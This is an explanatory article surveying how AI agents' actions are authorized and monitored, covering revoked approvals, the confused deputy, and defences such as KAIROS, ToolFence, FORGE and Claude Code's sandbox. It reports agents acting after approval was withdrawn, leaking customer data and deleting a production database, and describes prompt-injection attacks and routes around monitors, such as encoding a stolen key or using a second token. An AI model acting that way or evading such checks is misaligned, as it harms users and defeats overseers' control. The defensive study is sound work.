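When the service checked authority as part of the write, it made no unauthorized writes. This result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule. The more informative result is that the service also refused no legitimate writes in the runs where nothing had changed. Each model faced 42 refusals or changes that left a permitted way to finish. GPT found a permitted way in 30 of these cases and Qwen in 9.

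Ordinary benchmarks can miss when an agent acts after approval is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added revocable approvals to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew them just before the first change. Four of the models still made the change in every run, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

### Publishing code after approval has gone

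The next tests used OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. Each model had to fix two old bugs in a software library, test the fixes and publish them. The live and staging versions of the code were in a repository outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it worked. In some runs, the owner silently revoked permission to publish the live version after the agent had read the approval.

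GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs in which approval was withdrawn and nothing checked for it. They published the live version in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests every time. With the check, the repository refused all 12 attempts. In 11 of those runs, the agents then published to staging, which had its own approval, as their instructions told them to do if they lost permission for the live version. In the other run, the agent stopped. The repository also accepted all 12 publications in runs where permission still stood. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their results provide little evidence.

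LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, but it then runs the call without checking whether anything changed during the wait. A better model could not have prevented this failure, because the model has no turn between the approval and the action. In 23 runs where the owner changed something in that interval, LangChain carried out all 28 pending changes without valid authority. In matching runs, an added check blocked all 28.

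These refusals may block changes that the approver still wants. The tests tied each approval to the whole version of a ticket, so an edit to a field that the agent had never read could invalidate the approval. This caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models. All five models also sent two changes together, both approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the service refused the second. That follows the rule, but it would annoy an approver who had meant to allow both.

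### What the check costs

CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program to make the same decision. The complete process, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average. This comparison leaves out most of the time that would be added to a service that currently checks nothing, because the simpler program also made reservations.

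Competition for the same record matters more. When sixteen workers held reservations for the same version of a ticket, one succeeded and the other fifteen had to start again. A longer reservation wouldn't have helped them, because the version they had permission to change no longer existed.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a model of the scheme. In the model, every change has one complete justification at the moment of the write, and a reservation works only once and only for its exact effect.

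The proofs assume that every protected change passes through the check and that the check and write are indivisible. They also assume the policy lists every relevant fact. If it leaves out the contents of a script, for example, a rewritten script will pass the check. The services that issue evidence must issue correct evidence and never reuse an identifier. A service that wrongly attached version 8 to approval 3 would recreate the false permission from the ticket example. The time limit on reservations depends on reasonably accurate clocks.

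The Lean proofs do not cover whether the Python programs match the model, or what happens after a crash. The two prototypes with separate services also do not fully meet the assumption about honest evidence. One took the ticket version from the agent's observation instead of the approval record, although the two versions matched in the tests.

The scheme has done badly in at least one outside test. W. Shu, who designed a competing system, reported that a reimplementation of the scheme allowed about 45% invalid changes on a set of attacks. Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and a different final check, and that the attacks tested extra requirements. The reply is reasonable, but it also means the protection depends heavily on how each adopter writes the policy.

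### Two agents and one permitted purchase

An approval can be used up while it is still valid. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the job to two purchasing agents. Each of the two stays within its limit of one item, but together they can buy two.

To prevent this, the agents need a shared record. Before agent A buys anything, the system checks that one purchase remains and reserves it for A in the same indivisible step, so agent B finds nothing left. If checking and reserving were separate steps, both agents could see that one purchase remains and claim it.

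The alternative is to divide the limit in advance. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of 10 and spend 6 each. Both appear to be within budget because neither has a record of the other's spending. Separate allowances of 5 would prevent the overspend without a shared record, but an agent that needed 6 couldn't borrow from one that needed only 2. They are more useful when the connection between agents fails, since each agent can keep spending its own share.

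Even a single agent can break the same limit by retrying. Suppose A sends its order and gets no reply. The shop may have received the order, so sending it again could buy a second item. If both requests carry the same identifier, a shop that tracks identifiers can recognise and ignore the repeat. But Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might split the order or switch to another tool, and the new request would have a different identifier. The shared record has to keep the purchase reserved even when the agent changes its plan.

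In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) show how a refund can lead to overspending. A coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes A has failed, takes back A's allowance and gives it to B. B makes a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three.

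Their solution is to keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is proof of what happened to it. At all times,

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Here "quarantined" covers requests that may have taken effect. After A's timeout, B's payment is committed and A's is quarantined. Together they use up the allowance of two payments, so B cannot spend again. The drawback is that A's payment may have failed with no way to prove it. The system can then write off that part of the allowance as forfeited, and if A's payment did fail, the coordinator will have made only one of its two permitted payments. Zhu and Wang tested this only in a limited formal model and small experiments with simulated crashes.

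A similar choice arises when a transfer needs a manager's approval. The system can set the money aside while the manager decides, or check the budget again afterwards. In Peng and Wu's tests with competing transfers, checking again prevented overspending, but other transfers used the money first, so none of the pending approvals could be used. Setting the money aside preserved all the approvals, but it meant refusing other transfers that the budget might have covered.

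### What revocation cannot undo

Withdrawing an agent's permission should also stop the agents it has delegated work to, unless they have permission from another source. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called VERA that records who has delegated authority to whom. When someone withdraws a delegation, agents that depended on it lose access, but an agent with another valid chain of authority keeps its access.

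Even with a perfect record of delegations, revoking access only blocks later requests. An agent that loses access to a database may already have copied data into its notes or a draft report, and separate controls have to cover those copies. Cancelling an agent's credential also doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The service carrying out the request would have to stop it, and some services can't.

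Revoking permission also doesn't show whether an earlier action took effect. If an agent's order has timed out, revocation prevents a retry, but someone still has to ask the shop whether the first order went through. A refund may make up for an unwanted purchase, but no one can recall a confidential document once the recipient has it.

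## Can the check stop an agent that misuses authority it really has?

An agent can misuse its authority while every approval is still in force. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the agent emailed the summary to Bob instead of Alice. Programs on shared computers were already failing this way in the 1970s.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX with statistics on which language features people used. To let it write there, Hardy's team gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write any file in SYSX.

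SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The obvious repairs all fail. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but its programmers wrote the code before that directory name existed, and somebody with access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever the list changed. The code had been correct until the team granted the licence.

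Hardy traces the problem to a program that runs "with authority stemming from two sources". The compiler was meant to use its own licence to write statistics and the customer's permissions to write debugging output, but when it asked to open a file, it couldn't indicate which authority it meant to use. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening files also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

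His remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply one for the destination. A customer without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for it and could not send output there just by naming the file.

### An agent in the compiler's place

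*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. A user asks an agent to pay a certain amount to the recipient named in a bill. The agent then reads a message from an attacker telling it to use a different account. This is prompt injection, in which text an agent reads causes it to follow someone other than its user. If the agent complies, the bank receives the user's genuine credential, a permitted operation, the right amount and the attacker's account number. The attacker has no right to the user's money, just as Tymshare's customer had no right to write to BILL. Each only had to supply a name to a program that did have the authority.

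The agent is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, whereas a model receives the user's request, the bill and the attacker's message as text in one context, and may treat any of it as an instruction. Capabilities are also harder to hand out. Software can create a permission for a single payee if the user names one, but if the user says to pay whoever the bill names, something has to work out the payee after the agent has started reading.

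The bank can't do this. Like Railway's server, it has no record of the user's task, and it can't tell whether the account number came from the bill or the attacker's message. The bank could require the user to approve the exact payee, as Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check does. But then the user has to look up the payee, which was part of the job they gave the agent. Li and colleagues also note that people accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

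Sometimes the service that receives a request has no reason to refuse it. An agent may need a customer's age and income for one purpose but have no permission to send them to a marketing company. The database made its check when the agent read the data, and the marketing company may want the data. Protecting the customer requires a check at the point where the data leaves the agent's side.

Telling the model about the restriction isn't enough, as Dong, Lu and colleagues found in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026). They gave five models a product-offer task and an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation. In most sessions they added a memo claiming that the offer had to include these details. In 90 sessions the instructions restricted use of the details, but in 40 of those the model still copied at least one into its tool call. Under the strictest wording, which placed the privacy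 rule above any memo, this happened in 8 of 30 sessions. Each of the three Claude models broke this version of the rule at least once, while the two DeepSeek models never did. All the sessions used one artificial task, so the figures don't show how often deployed agents leak data.

### A monitor around the whole machine

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the check at the edge of a small virtual machine that contains the agent. The monitor runs outside it, on the host computer. Inside, the agent can run any command and write any script, but it can change the user's working files or contact the outside world only through channels that the monitor controls. Tool calls and scripts the agent wrote both reach the monitor as file operations or network requests. Hiding a request in a script can defeat a check in the harness, but it does not bypass this monitor.

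Hempel and colleagues separate confinement from authorization. Confinement means nothing the agent does takes effect outside the virtual machine until the monitor releases it. Authorization means the monitor releases the right things. KAIROS guarantees confinement even for a completely hostile agent, if some assumptions about the surrounding system hold. It doesn't guarantee authorization, which the researchers could only measure.

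Whoever deploys KAIROS writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor then makes one of three decisions about each file change or outgoing request:

- **Refuse**, if an explicit rule forbids it. A rule might forbid deleting a repository's history, for example.
- **Release**, if the values that steer it came from a trusted source and its destination may receive any sensitive data it contains. The steering values are things like the recipient, the web address or the command to run.
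- **Defer**, in every other case.

The monitor can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text. Let *T* be the set of values that the agent has received from trusted sources, including the user's request if the policy trusts it. A value *x* in an outgoing request counts as trusted if

∃t ∈ T: norm(x) = norm(t)

where norm removes spaces and differences in capitalisation. If the user's request contains Alice's email address, a message to that address passes this test. An address that the agent found on a web page has no match in *T*, so the monitor defers the message. For sensitive data, the monitor searches the request for any piece of sensitive text that the agent has read. A missed match does more harm here. Failing to recognise a trusted address only causes a deferral, but failing to recognise a private key can let it out.

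A "decision oracle" settles the cases the monitor defers. It can be a person, but in the tests it was a language model with no tools, separate from the agent. It receives the user's task, the policy, a record of the agent's actions and the origin of each value. It can release or refuse only deferred requests, so it can't overturn the monitor's refusals. If it fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the request.

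### Holding a change until its purpose is clear

Deferring is useful because an attack and legitimate work can begin with the same step. Suppose Alice asks an agent to set up a code repository, and the agent finds a guide with instructions to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before saving each set of changes. Legitimate guides include the same instructions, so refusing every such hook would break legitimate setups, but allowing them all could let the agent install a malicious one. Under Schneider's theorem, a monitor that can only allow an action or stop the program has to do one or the other at this point.

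KAIROS holds the hook back and lets the agent continue as if the hook had been installed. When the agent later saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send Alice's private key to the attacker. The policy blocks that request, which gives the oracle good evidence for discarding the hook.

For files, the monitor leaves the real working directory untouched and stores the agent's changes in a separate layer. The agent sees the two combined, so its changes appear to have worked. If the oracle approves the changes, the monitor merges the layer into the real directory. Otherwise it deletes the layer.

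Network requests are harder because nobody can take one back after sending it. KAIROS passes all traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. If a deferred request would change something, such as posting a message, the proxy holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the request fetches a page, the agent needs the real reply, so the oracle has to decide before the proxy sends it.

The stand-in reply can cause confusion. If the oracle refuses a held request, the reply is still in the model's context, so KAIROS has to tell the agent that the request was never sent. The prototype can also hold only one group of changes at a time. If the agent does something else that needs holding, the oracle has to decide on the existing group early, perhaps before it has the evidence it needs.

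### Most of the tasks, few of the attacks

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates applications such as banking and email and hides an attacker's instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. On the 97 tasks without an attack, the agent completed 85.1% with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. The researchers ran each configuration once, so the small improvement may be due to chance. CaMeL, a system that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else, let 0.2% of attacks succeed but completed 38.0% of the tasks.

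They then switched off deferral and refused everything the policy didn't release. Attack success didn't change measurably, but the share of attack-free tasks completed fell to 42.7%. So on this benchmark the policy provided the security, and deferring to the oracle let more tasks finish. Without an attack, the policy released 83% of the agent's outgoing actions by itself, so the oracle only had to judge the rest, and it wrongly refused one of them.

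Two harder benchmarks exposed weaknesses in KAIROS. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to keep revising its plan, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% reported for an undefended agent. Later steps often depended on something the monitor was still holding. On AutoDojo, where an attacker uses a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the attacker's instructions in that document as the user's own.

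The delay is about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Calls to the oracle increased token use, the usual basis for charging, by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

However, the benchmark scores are weak evidence of confinement. AgentDojo's tools are only simulated objects in memory, so there was no virtual machine for an attack to escape. An adapter passed each simulated tool call to the monitor, and the policy specified which argument of each tool named the destination. At a real boundary, the monitor would receive a file path or a network request without that information. It would presumably defer more often, and the oracle would have to infer more.

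Confinement requires that the monitored channels be the only way out and that the host computer and monitor work correctly. KAIROS also lets the agent communicate freely with the company that provides its model, so it must assume that the company isn't working with the attacker. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that breaks out of the virtual machine or leaks data through a covert channel, such as the timing of its requests.

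Authorization depends on a sound policy and on the more doubtful assumption that the agent won't disguise the values it sends, even if it obeys an attacker completely. An attacker could tell the agent to encode a private key before sending it, and the text comparison would miss it. The monitor would still defer a request to an unknown address. But if the user's task involved posting to a public website, the agent could presumably publish the encoded key there without the monitor consulting the oracle.

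### Monitors that inspect the tool call

ToolFence checks a call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs. The monitor therefore has the tool's name and the meaning of each argument, which are no longer available to KAIROS at the edge of the virtual machine. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and a trusted description of the tools, but no outside content. It produces capabilities that, like Hardy's, combine a permission with a particular target. Each capability specifies a tool, how often the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. For the payment, a capability could require that the account number appear in the output of the tool that read the bill. An ordinary program then enforces these conditions. If the agent needs a step that the capabilities don't cover, another isolated model decides whether to allow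 it.

The design therefore depends on trusting the user's request, the program that intercepts the calls, and the two models that write and extend the permissions. When Li and colleagues removed the conditions on arguments in one set of tests, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The design was weakest on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack over several records so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. There, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded against an agent running Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%. The model that reviews new permissions sometimes approved overly broad ones.

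Checking the source of an argument also fails when the user has been deceived. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence allows the payment because the number comes from the user, the most trusted source.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that hooks into the code an agent framework uses to call tools and send web requests. FORGE builds a graph of which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, and applies rules written in the logic language Datalog. One example is

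```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The check blocks an action if it sends something outside, depends on secret data, and could have been influenced by untrusted content. The "secret" and "untrusted" labels both spread through the dependency graph, so an email that depends on a summary of a secret file counts as depending on the file.

FORGE depends on its hooks covering every route, the graph being complete, and the rules matching what the user wants. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE misses code that opens a raw network connection without using the instrumented libraries. KAIROS would catch that connection at the edge of the virtual machine.

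Dong and colleagues also built a monitor that inspects each argument before a tool runs. It permits a piece of data only for a particular source, purpose, destination and field, and it can also cover values calculated from protected data. For example, a policy might allow a "premium" label based on a customer's income to be used for financing but not for marketing. The monitor would then block a marketing call that contains "premium", even if the income itself doesn't appear. But someone has to register the calculation in advance, and the monitor misses paraphrases. It also relies on the data's labels and the task's recorded purpose being correct. In a test on 12 artificial sessions, it blocked all 12 forbidden calls, and in a second test it blocked nine forbidden calls and allowed three permitted ones. These results show that the program runs as designed, but not that it would stop a real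 attack.

The other three monitors have results on AgentDojo:

| Monitor | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with the monitor | Attack-free tasks completed, without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| FORGE | GPT-4o | 14.1%, 0.9% | 83.7%, 62.5% |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because the models and attacks differ. FORGE's starting figures also come from an agent that already had a simple defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

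### Should the model's good conduct count for anything?

Palumbo and colleagues build on the view that a secure system should not rely on the model's good conduct, and they assume the model may attempt any action for any reason. In one of their tests, a GPT-4.1-mini agent was instructed in its prompt not to leak data, but it read a document containing instructions to send secret files to an outsider. It sent them in all five trials. With FORGE in place, no files got out. The privacy violations that Dong and colleagues recorded also suggest that a system should not rely on the model's conduct.

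In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the strongest models almost always stopped when notified that they no longer had approval. But the owner of a database usually can't choose which model its callers run.

The opposing view is that no external rule can fully express what a user wants, so a model's judgement remains necessary. Hempel and colleagues accept that a user's intent can rarely be specified in full beforehand. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a login code and tells the agent to enter it on another page. A rule against obeying outside content would stop the agent from logging in. Test results also support this view. Without a judging model, KAIROS completed about half as many attack-free tasks. When ToolFence could no longer grant new permissions, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% the agent completed with no defence.

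Yet removing the judging model made almost no difference to the attacks in either system. This favours the first view, since the rules provided the security, but the benchmarks suited those rules because most of the attacks introduce a new recipient or address, which a rule about sources catches. Hempel and colleagues point out that no existing benchmark builds an attack entirely from steps that are legitimate on their own.

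Some intentions can also be written as rules. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's customer-service policy into Datalog and enforced it on three models. The average share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, partly because a refusal gave the agent a chance to correct its mistake, though one model did slightly worse. The airline had already written down its conditions for a refund, but few people write down such rules before asking an agent to sort their email.

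The two views conflict less if "the model" means the agent itself. The judgement that made KAIROS useful came from a separate model with no tools and a limited set of choices. A designer can ignore the agent's assessment of its own actions and still use a separate model to interpret the user's request. That model also reads text the attacker wrote, so the attacker can fool it, as the AutoDojo results show. An explicit rule that the model can't override protects against this. Hempel and colleagues left such rules out of their benchmark policies because rules written with knowledge of the attacks would have inflated the results.

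KAIROS also relies partly on the agent's conduct, since it assumes that the agent won't disguise data. Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy that avoids this assumption by blocking consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted, no matter how the agent rewrites what it read. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Under their more selective policy, the agent completed 62.5% of the attack-free tasks, but under this one it completed 33.2%, which would be too few for most users.

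A monitor like KAIROS might have saved PocketOS's database. Unless the policy had allowed the request to Railway, the monitor would have held the deletion and shown the oracle the user's task, which didn't call for deleting anything. But if Crane had asked the agent to delete an unused staging volume and it had picked the production volume by mistake, the deletion would have fitted the task, and the oracle could easily have released it. Only Railway's server had the records to show that it was the wrong volume.

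## Which agent deployments put the check where the agent cannot reach it?

KAIROS keeps its monitor outside the agent's virtual machine, and Railway's server runs on computers that Railway controls. Many other products run the check much closer to the agent, sometimes in the same program. This matters more when the agent writes and runs code, because it may be able to change anything its user can change. An agent that only picks tools from a list has few ways to interfere with a check beside it.

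Four questions help to compare deployments:

- Can the agent alter the code that enforces the check, or the settings that switch it on?
- Can it change the policy, or approve its own actions?
- Can it reach the resource by a route that avoids the check?
- Does it hold a credential that the resource accepts directly?

The questions about code and policy test whether the check is tamperproof in Anderson's sense, and the one about routes tests whether it is always invoked. An unchecked route is useful to an agent only if the agent has a credential that the resource accepts. For example, an agent that finds an open network path to the shop's refund service gains nothing if the service accepts only the gateway's credential and the agent doesn't have it. An agent that does hold a credential is less worrying when the resource itself enforces the credential's limits, because those limits then apply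 on every route.

A deployment can do well on these questions and still have a bad policy, as Railway's did for the token at PocketOS.

### Instructions with nothing behind them

Developers often give a coding agent its rules in a text file that the harness adds to the model's context. In Anthropic's Claude Code, this file is CLAUDE.md. Anthropic explains that the text shapes what the model tries to do but doesn't change what Claude Code allows. If the file is the only safeguard, the deployment has no enforced check on the agent.

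Security rules for agents often seem to have no enforcement behind them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of files that give agents instructions, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. A rule like "never touch the production database" was usually just a request to the model.

The request can also get lost in a long conversation, because many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary. In another set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and carrying them forward preserved most of them.

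### Checks inside the agent's own program

An agent framework is a library that developers use to connect a model to tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three frameworks to see what happens between the model proposing a tool call and the tool running. The three were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payments company Stripe's agent toolkit.

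All three control which tools the agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are permitted. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. If the tool changes the bank account that receives a merchant's payments, LangChain runs it with an attacker's account number just as it would with the merchant's own. LlamaIndex works much the same way.

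Stripe's toolkit is the riskiest of the three because it handles money. It limits the agent to a fixed list of actions, and the Stripe key behind it can also be restricted. Within those limits, the public code passes on whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies. Stripe's servers apply the key's restrictions, so the agent cannot reach that check, but the restrictions are as coarse as an MCP scope that allows refunds of any size. Stripe's hosted service may make further checks, which the audit did not cover.

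Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the gap with a mock merchant account. LangChain's normal code carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payments to an attacker. The audit is one researcher's reading of default settings, and a developer can add an approval step or another check. But *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the approval gates in five frameworks did not always hold back related actions while a person was deciding.

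The gap matters more with cheap models. A companion test gave 27 models simulated tools and text written to manipulate them. The 12 models priced for heavy use attempted the unauthorized action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models, though some flagship models had much higher rates.

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's proposed check, compares each call with a policy that an operator wrote. It blocks calls to any tool the policy does not list, and calls in which a restricted argument has a value that is not on the approved list for that argument. A payment amount must be a number between zero and a ceiling. Some actions also need an identifier from the application so that ScopeGate can catch repeated requests. ScopeGate blocked the redirected payment because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

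ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attacks. In a further test, a model spent 40 rounds trying to get past it and received the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. KAIJU hides such reasons from the model, but seeing them did not help the attacker in this short test against one small policy.

In these tests, ScopeGate ran inside the application, next to the framework. Mellafe Zuvic argues that its location doesn't matter as long as every call with side effects passes through it and the model can't reach the policy. That holds for the attacker he assumes, who controls what the agent reads but can't change code. But it doesn't hold for an agent that can run its own code in the same process, because that agent could change ScopeGate or call the tool without it.

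Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) acknowledge this limit in their own system, Agenra, a policy language with a monitor whose core they verified in Lean. In their main example, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to Alice once, at her address in a particular directory. The agent refers to stored values by labels and the monitor looks up the values itself, so the agent can't submit the private report while claiming to send only the public fields. A failed attempt still counts as the one permitted send, so the agent can't use a failure as a reason to send again.

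In Agenra, the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. However, the prototype enforces this separation with objects inside a single Python process, and the researchers write that this "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". Agenra therefore suits an agent that can only make requests through its interface. The proofs assume that nobody modifies the monitor, so they offer little reassurance if the agent can run Python in the same process.

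### Coding agents on a developer's computer

Claude Code normally runs with the developer's access to files and networks. Its permission rules determine whether a tool call may start, and its sandbox limits what a shell command can reach while it runs. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code's process evaluates the rules, while the operating system enforces the sandbox.

As in Cedar, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. But rules about shell commands match text, and there is usually more than one way to write a command. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

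The sandbox is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the command's wording. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any others the developer has added. It has no direct network connection, so its requests go through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy's list of permitted domains starts empty.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the developer has set Claude Code to exit instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the mode, a person or a second model decides, Claude Code refuses automatically, or the command runs without approval. The developer can turn off these retries.

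The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead. Local MCP servers run with the developer's full access, and so do hooks, the scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. A developer can put all of these behind one boundary by running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic recommends this kind of setup for unattended work.

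Credentials are another weak point, because a sandboxed command can by default read almost any file, including those that contain passwords and tokens. If PocketOS's agent had worked in such a sandbox, it could still have read the Railway token. But its request to Railway would have had to wait for approval, unless someone had already allowed Railway's domain or the mode let every domain through. By default, the proxy filters requests by destination and doesn't read encrypted contents, so approval for Railway's domain would have let through a request to delete a volume as well as one to check its status.

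Claude Code can also hide a credential from sandboxed commands. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy acts as a small credential broker, replacing the placeholder with the real token only in requests to chosen hosts. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic but doesn't add any check on the contents. A command could therefore still use a hidden Railway token to delete a volume if Railway was one of the chosen hosts.

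An employer can use managed settings to take some of these decisions away from the developer. Those settings can require the sandbox, forbid retries outside it, and stop Claude Code from starting without it. A developer can still exempt particular commands through their own settings, because Anthropic provides no way to lock that option.

Managed settings are stronger when the employer installs them on the device than when they come from Anthropic's servers. Claude Code fetches the server settings when it starts and every hour, but if the first fetch ever made on a machine fails, it normally continues without them. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes this system as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and says that a user on an unmanaged computer doesn't need administrator rights to bypass it. An agent outside the sandbox has the same rights as that user. When the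 settings are installed on the device, the operating system can stop ordinary users, and agents running as them, from editing the settings.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar division, with one setting for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for approval, according to slides from UT Austin. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* offers to generate a requirements file that administrators can enforce on Codex users. For any coding agent, such a file protects the resources it covers only if the agent can't edit the file or run without it.

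### Hosted agents, gateways and services

A hosted coding agent runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can keep credentials off the agent's machine. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code on the web puts a program between the agent and GitHub. The program checks that each push (an upload of new code) goes only to the branch set for that session, then attaches the GitHub token, so the agent doesn't need one.

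An agent could bypass this check by using a second GitHub token from the project's files, as with the shop's forgotten API key. But a rule on GitHub's servers against changing the main branch would apply to both tokens.

A cloud gateway such as AgentCore has the same strength and weakness. According to AWS, its newer policy language can also use a score for how closely a request resembles an attack. The agent can't edit a rule that uses this score, but an attacker who controls what the agent writes may be able to affect the score.

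The table applies the four questions to the deployments described so far. The dates show when the documentation or audit was current.

| Deployment | Can the agent alter the check? | Can it change the rules or approve itself? | Is there an unchecked route? | Does it have a usable credential? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | There is no enforced check | There are no enforced rules | Yes | Any it can find | 25 November 2026 |
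| LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit, default settings | Yes, if it can run code in the same process | By default, no rules cover the values in a call | Yes, if it can run code in the same process | Yes, if it can read the application's keys | June 2026 |
| Agenra's prototype | Yes, if it can run Python in the same process | Not through its normal interface | Depends on the application | Depends on the application | 2026 |
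| Claude Code, sandbox off | Possibly, with a command that the rules or the user allow | Possibly, in the same way | Yes | Any the developer can read | 21 October 2026 |
| Claude Code, sandbox on, developer's own settings | Not from a sandboxed command | Not from a sandboxed command | Yes, through tools outside the sandbox | Yes, unless the developer blocks or hides it | 21 October 2026 |
| Claude Code, sandbox required by settings on the device | Not without administrator rights | Not the rules the employer has locked | Yes, through tools outside the sandbox | Yes, unless someone blocks or hides it | 24 November 2026 |
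| Claude Code on the web, pushing to GitHub | Not if the check runs outside the agent's session | Not if it can't change the branch setting | Yes, if it finds another GitHub token | It doesn't need one | Undated |
| AgentCore Gateway | No | Only if someone lets it edit the policy | Yes, if the service accepts other callers | Not if only the gateway has one | 27 November 2026 |
| Railway's API, deleting a volume | No | Possibly, with a token for the whole account | The 48-hour delay now covers the dashboard and the API | Yes, but Railway's server checks it | 1 May 2026 |

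For most products, the answer depends on how the product is set up, which makes them hard to compare by name. Two companies can both use Claude Code, but one company's agent may be able to read every password on a laptop while the other's works in an empty virtual machine.

Public surveys are starting to collect some of the relevant facts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records where deployed agents run, such as in a virtual machine or on the user's computer. It also covers safeguards against harmful actions, known incidents, ways to report vulnerabilities, and whether the developer's safety tests covered the agent or only the model. The index is useful for finding out what a company has disclosed, but knowing that an agent runs in a virtual machine isn't enough to answer the four questions, because the agent's owner may have put a production key inside the machine.

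### Who can change the rules

An agent that can change the authorization rules can give itself access without bypassing the check. Policy administration, the work of writing and changing those rules, therefore needs as much protection as the check itself.

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the project's directory but not change the settings files there. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit those files could grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. Developers can't exempt individual settings files. They can only turn off the sandbox's file protection altogether, and they can't do that from a project's own settings.

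The protection depends on which mode the developer chooses. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, including those for changes to its settings folder. Anthropic says to use this mode only in an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage, and employers can disable it.

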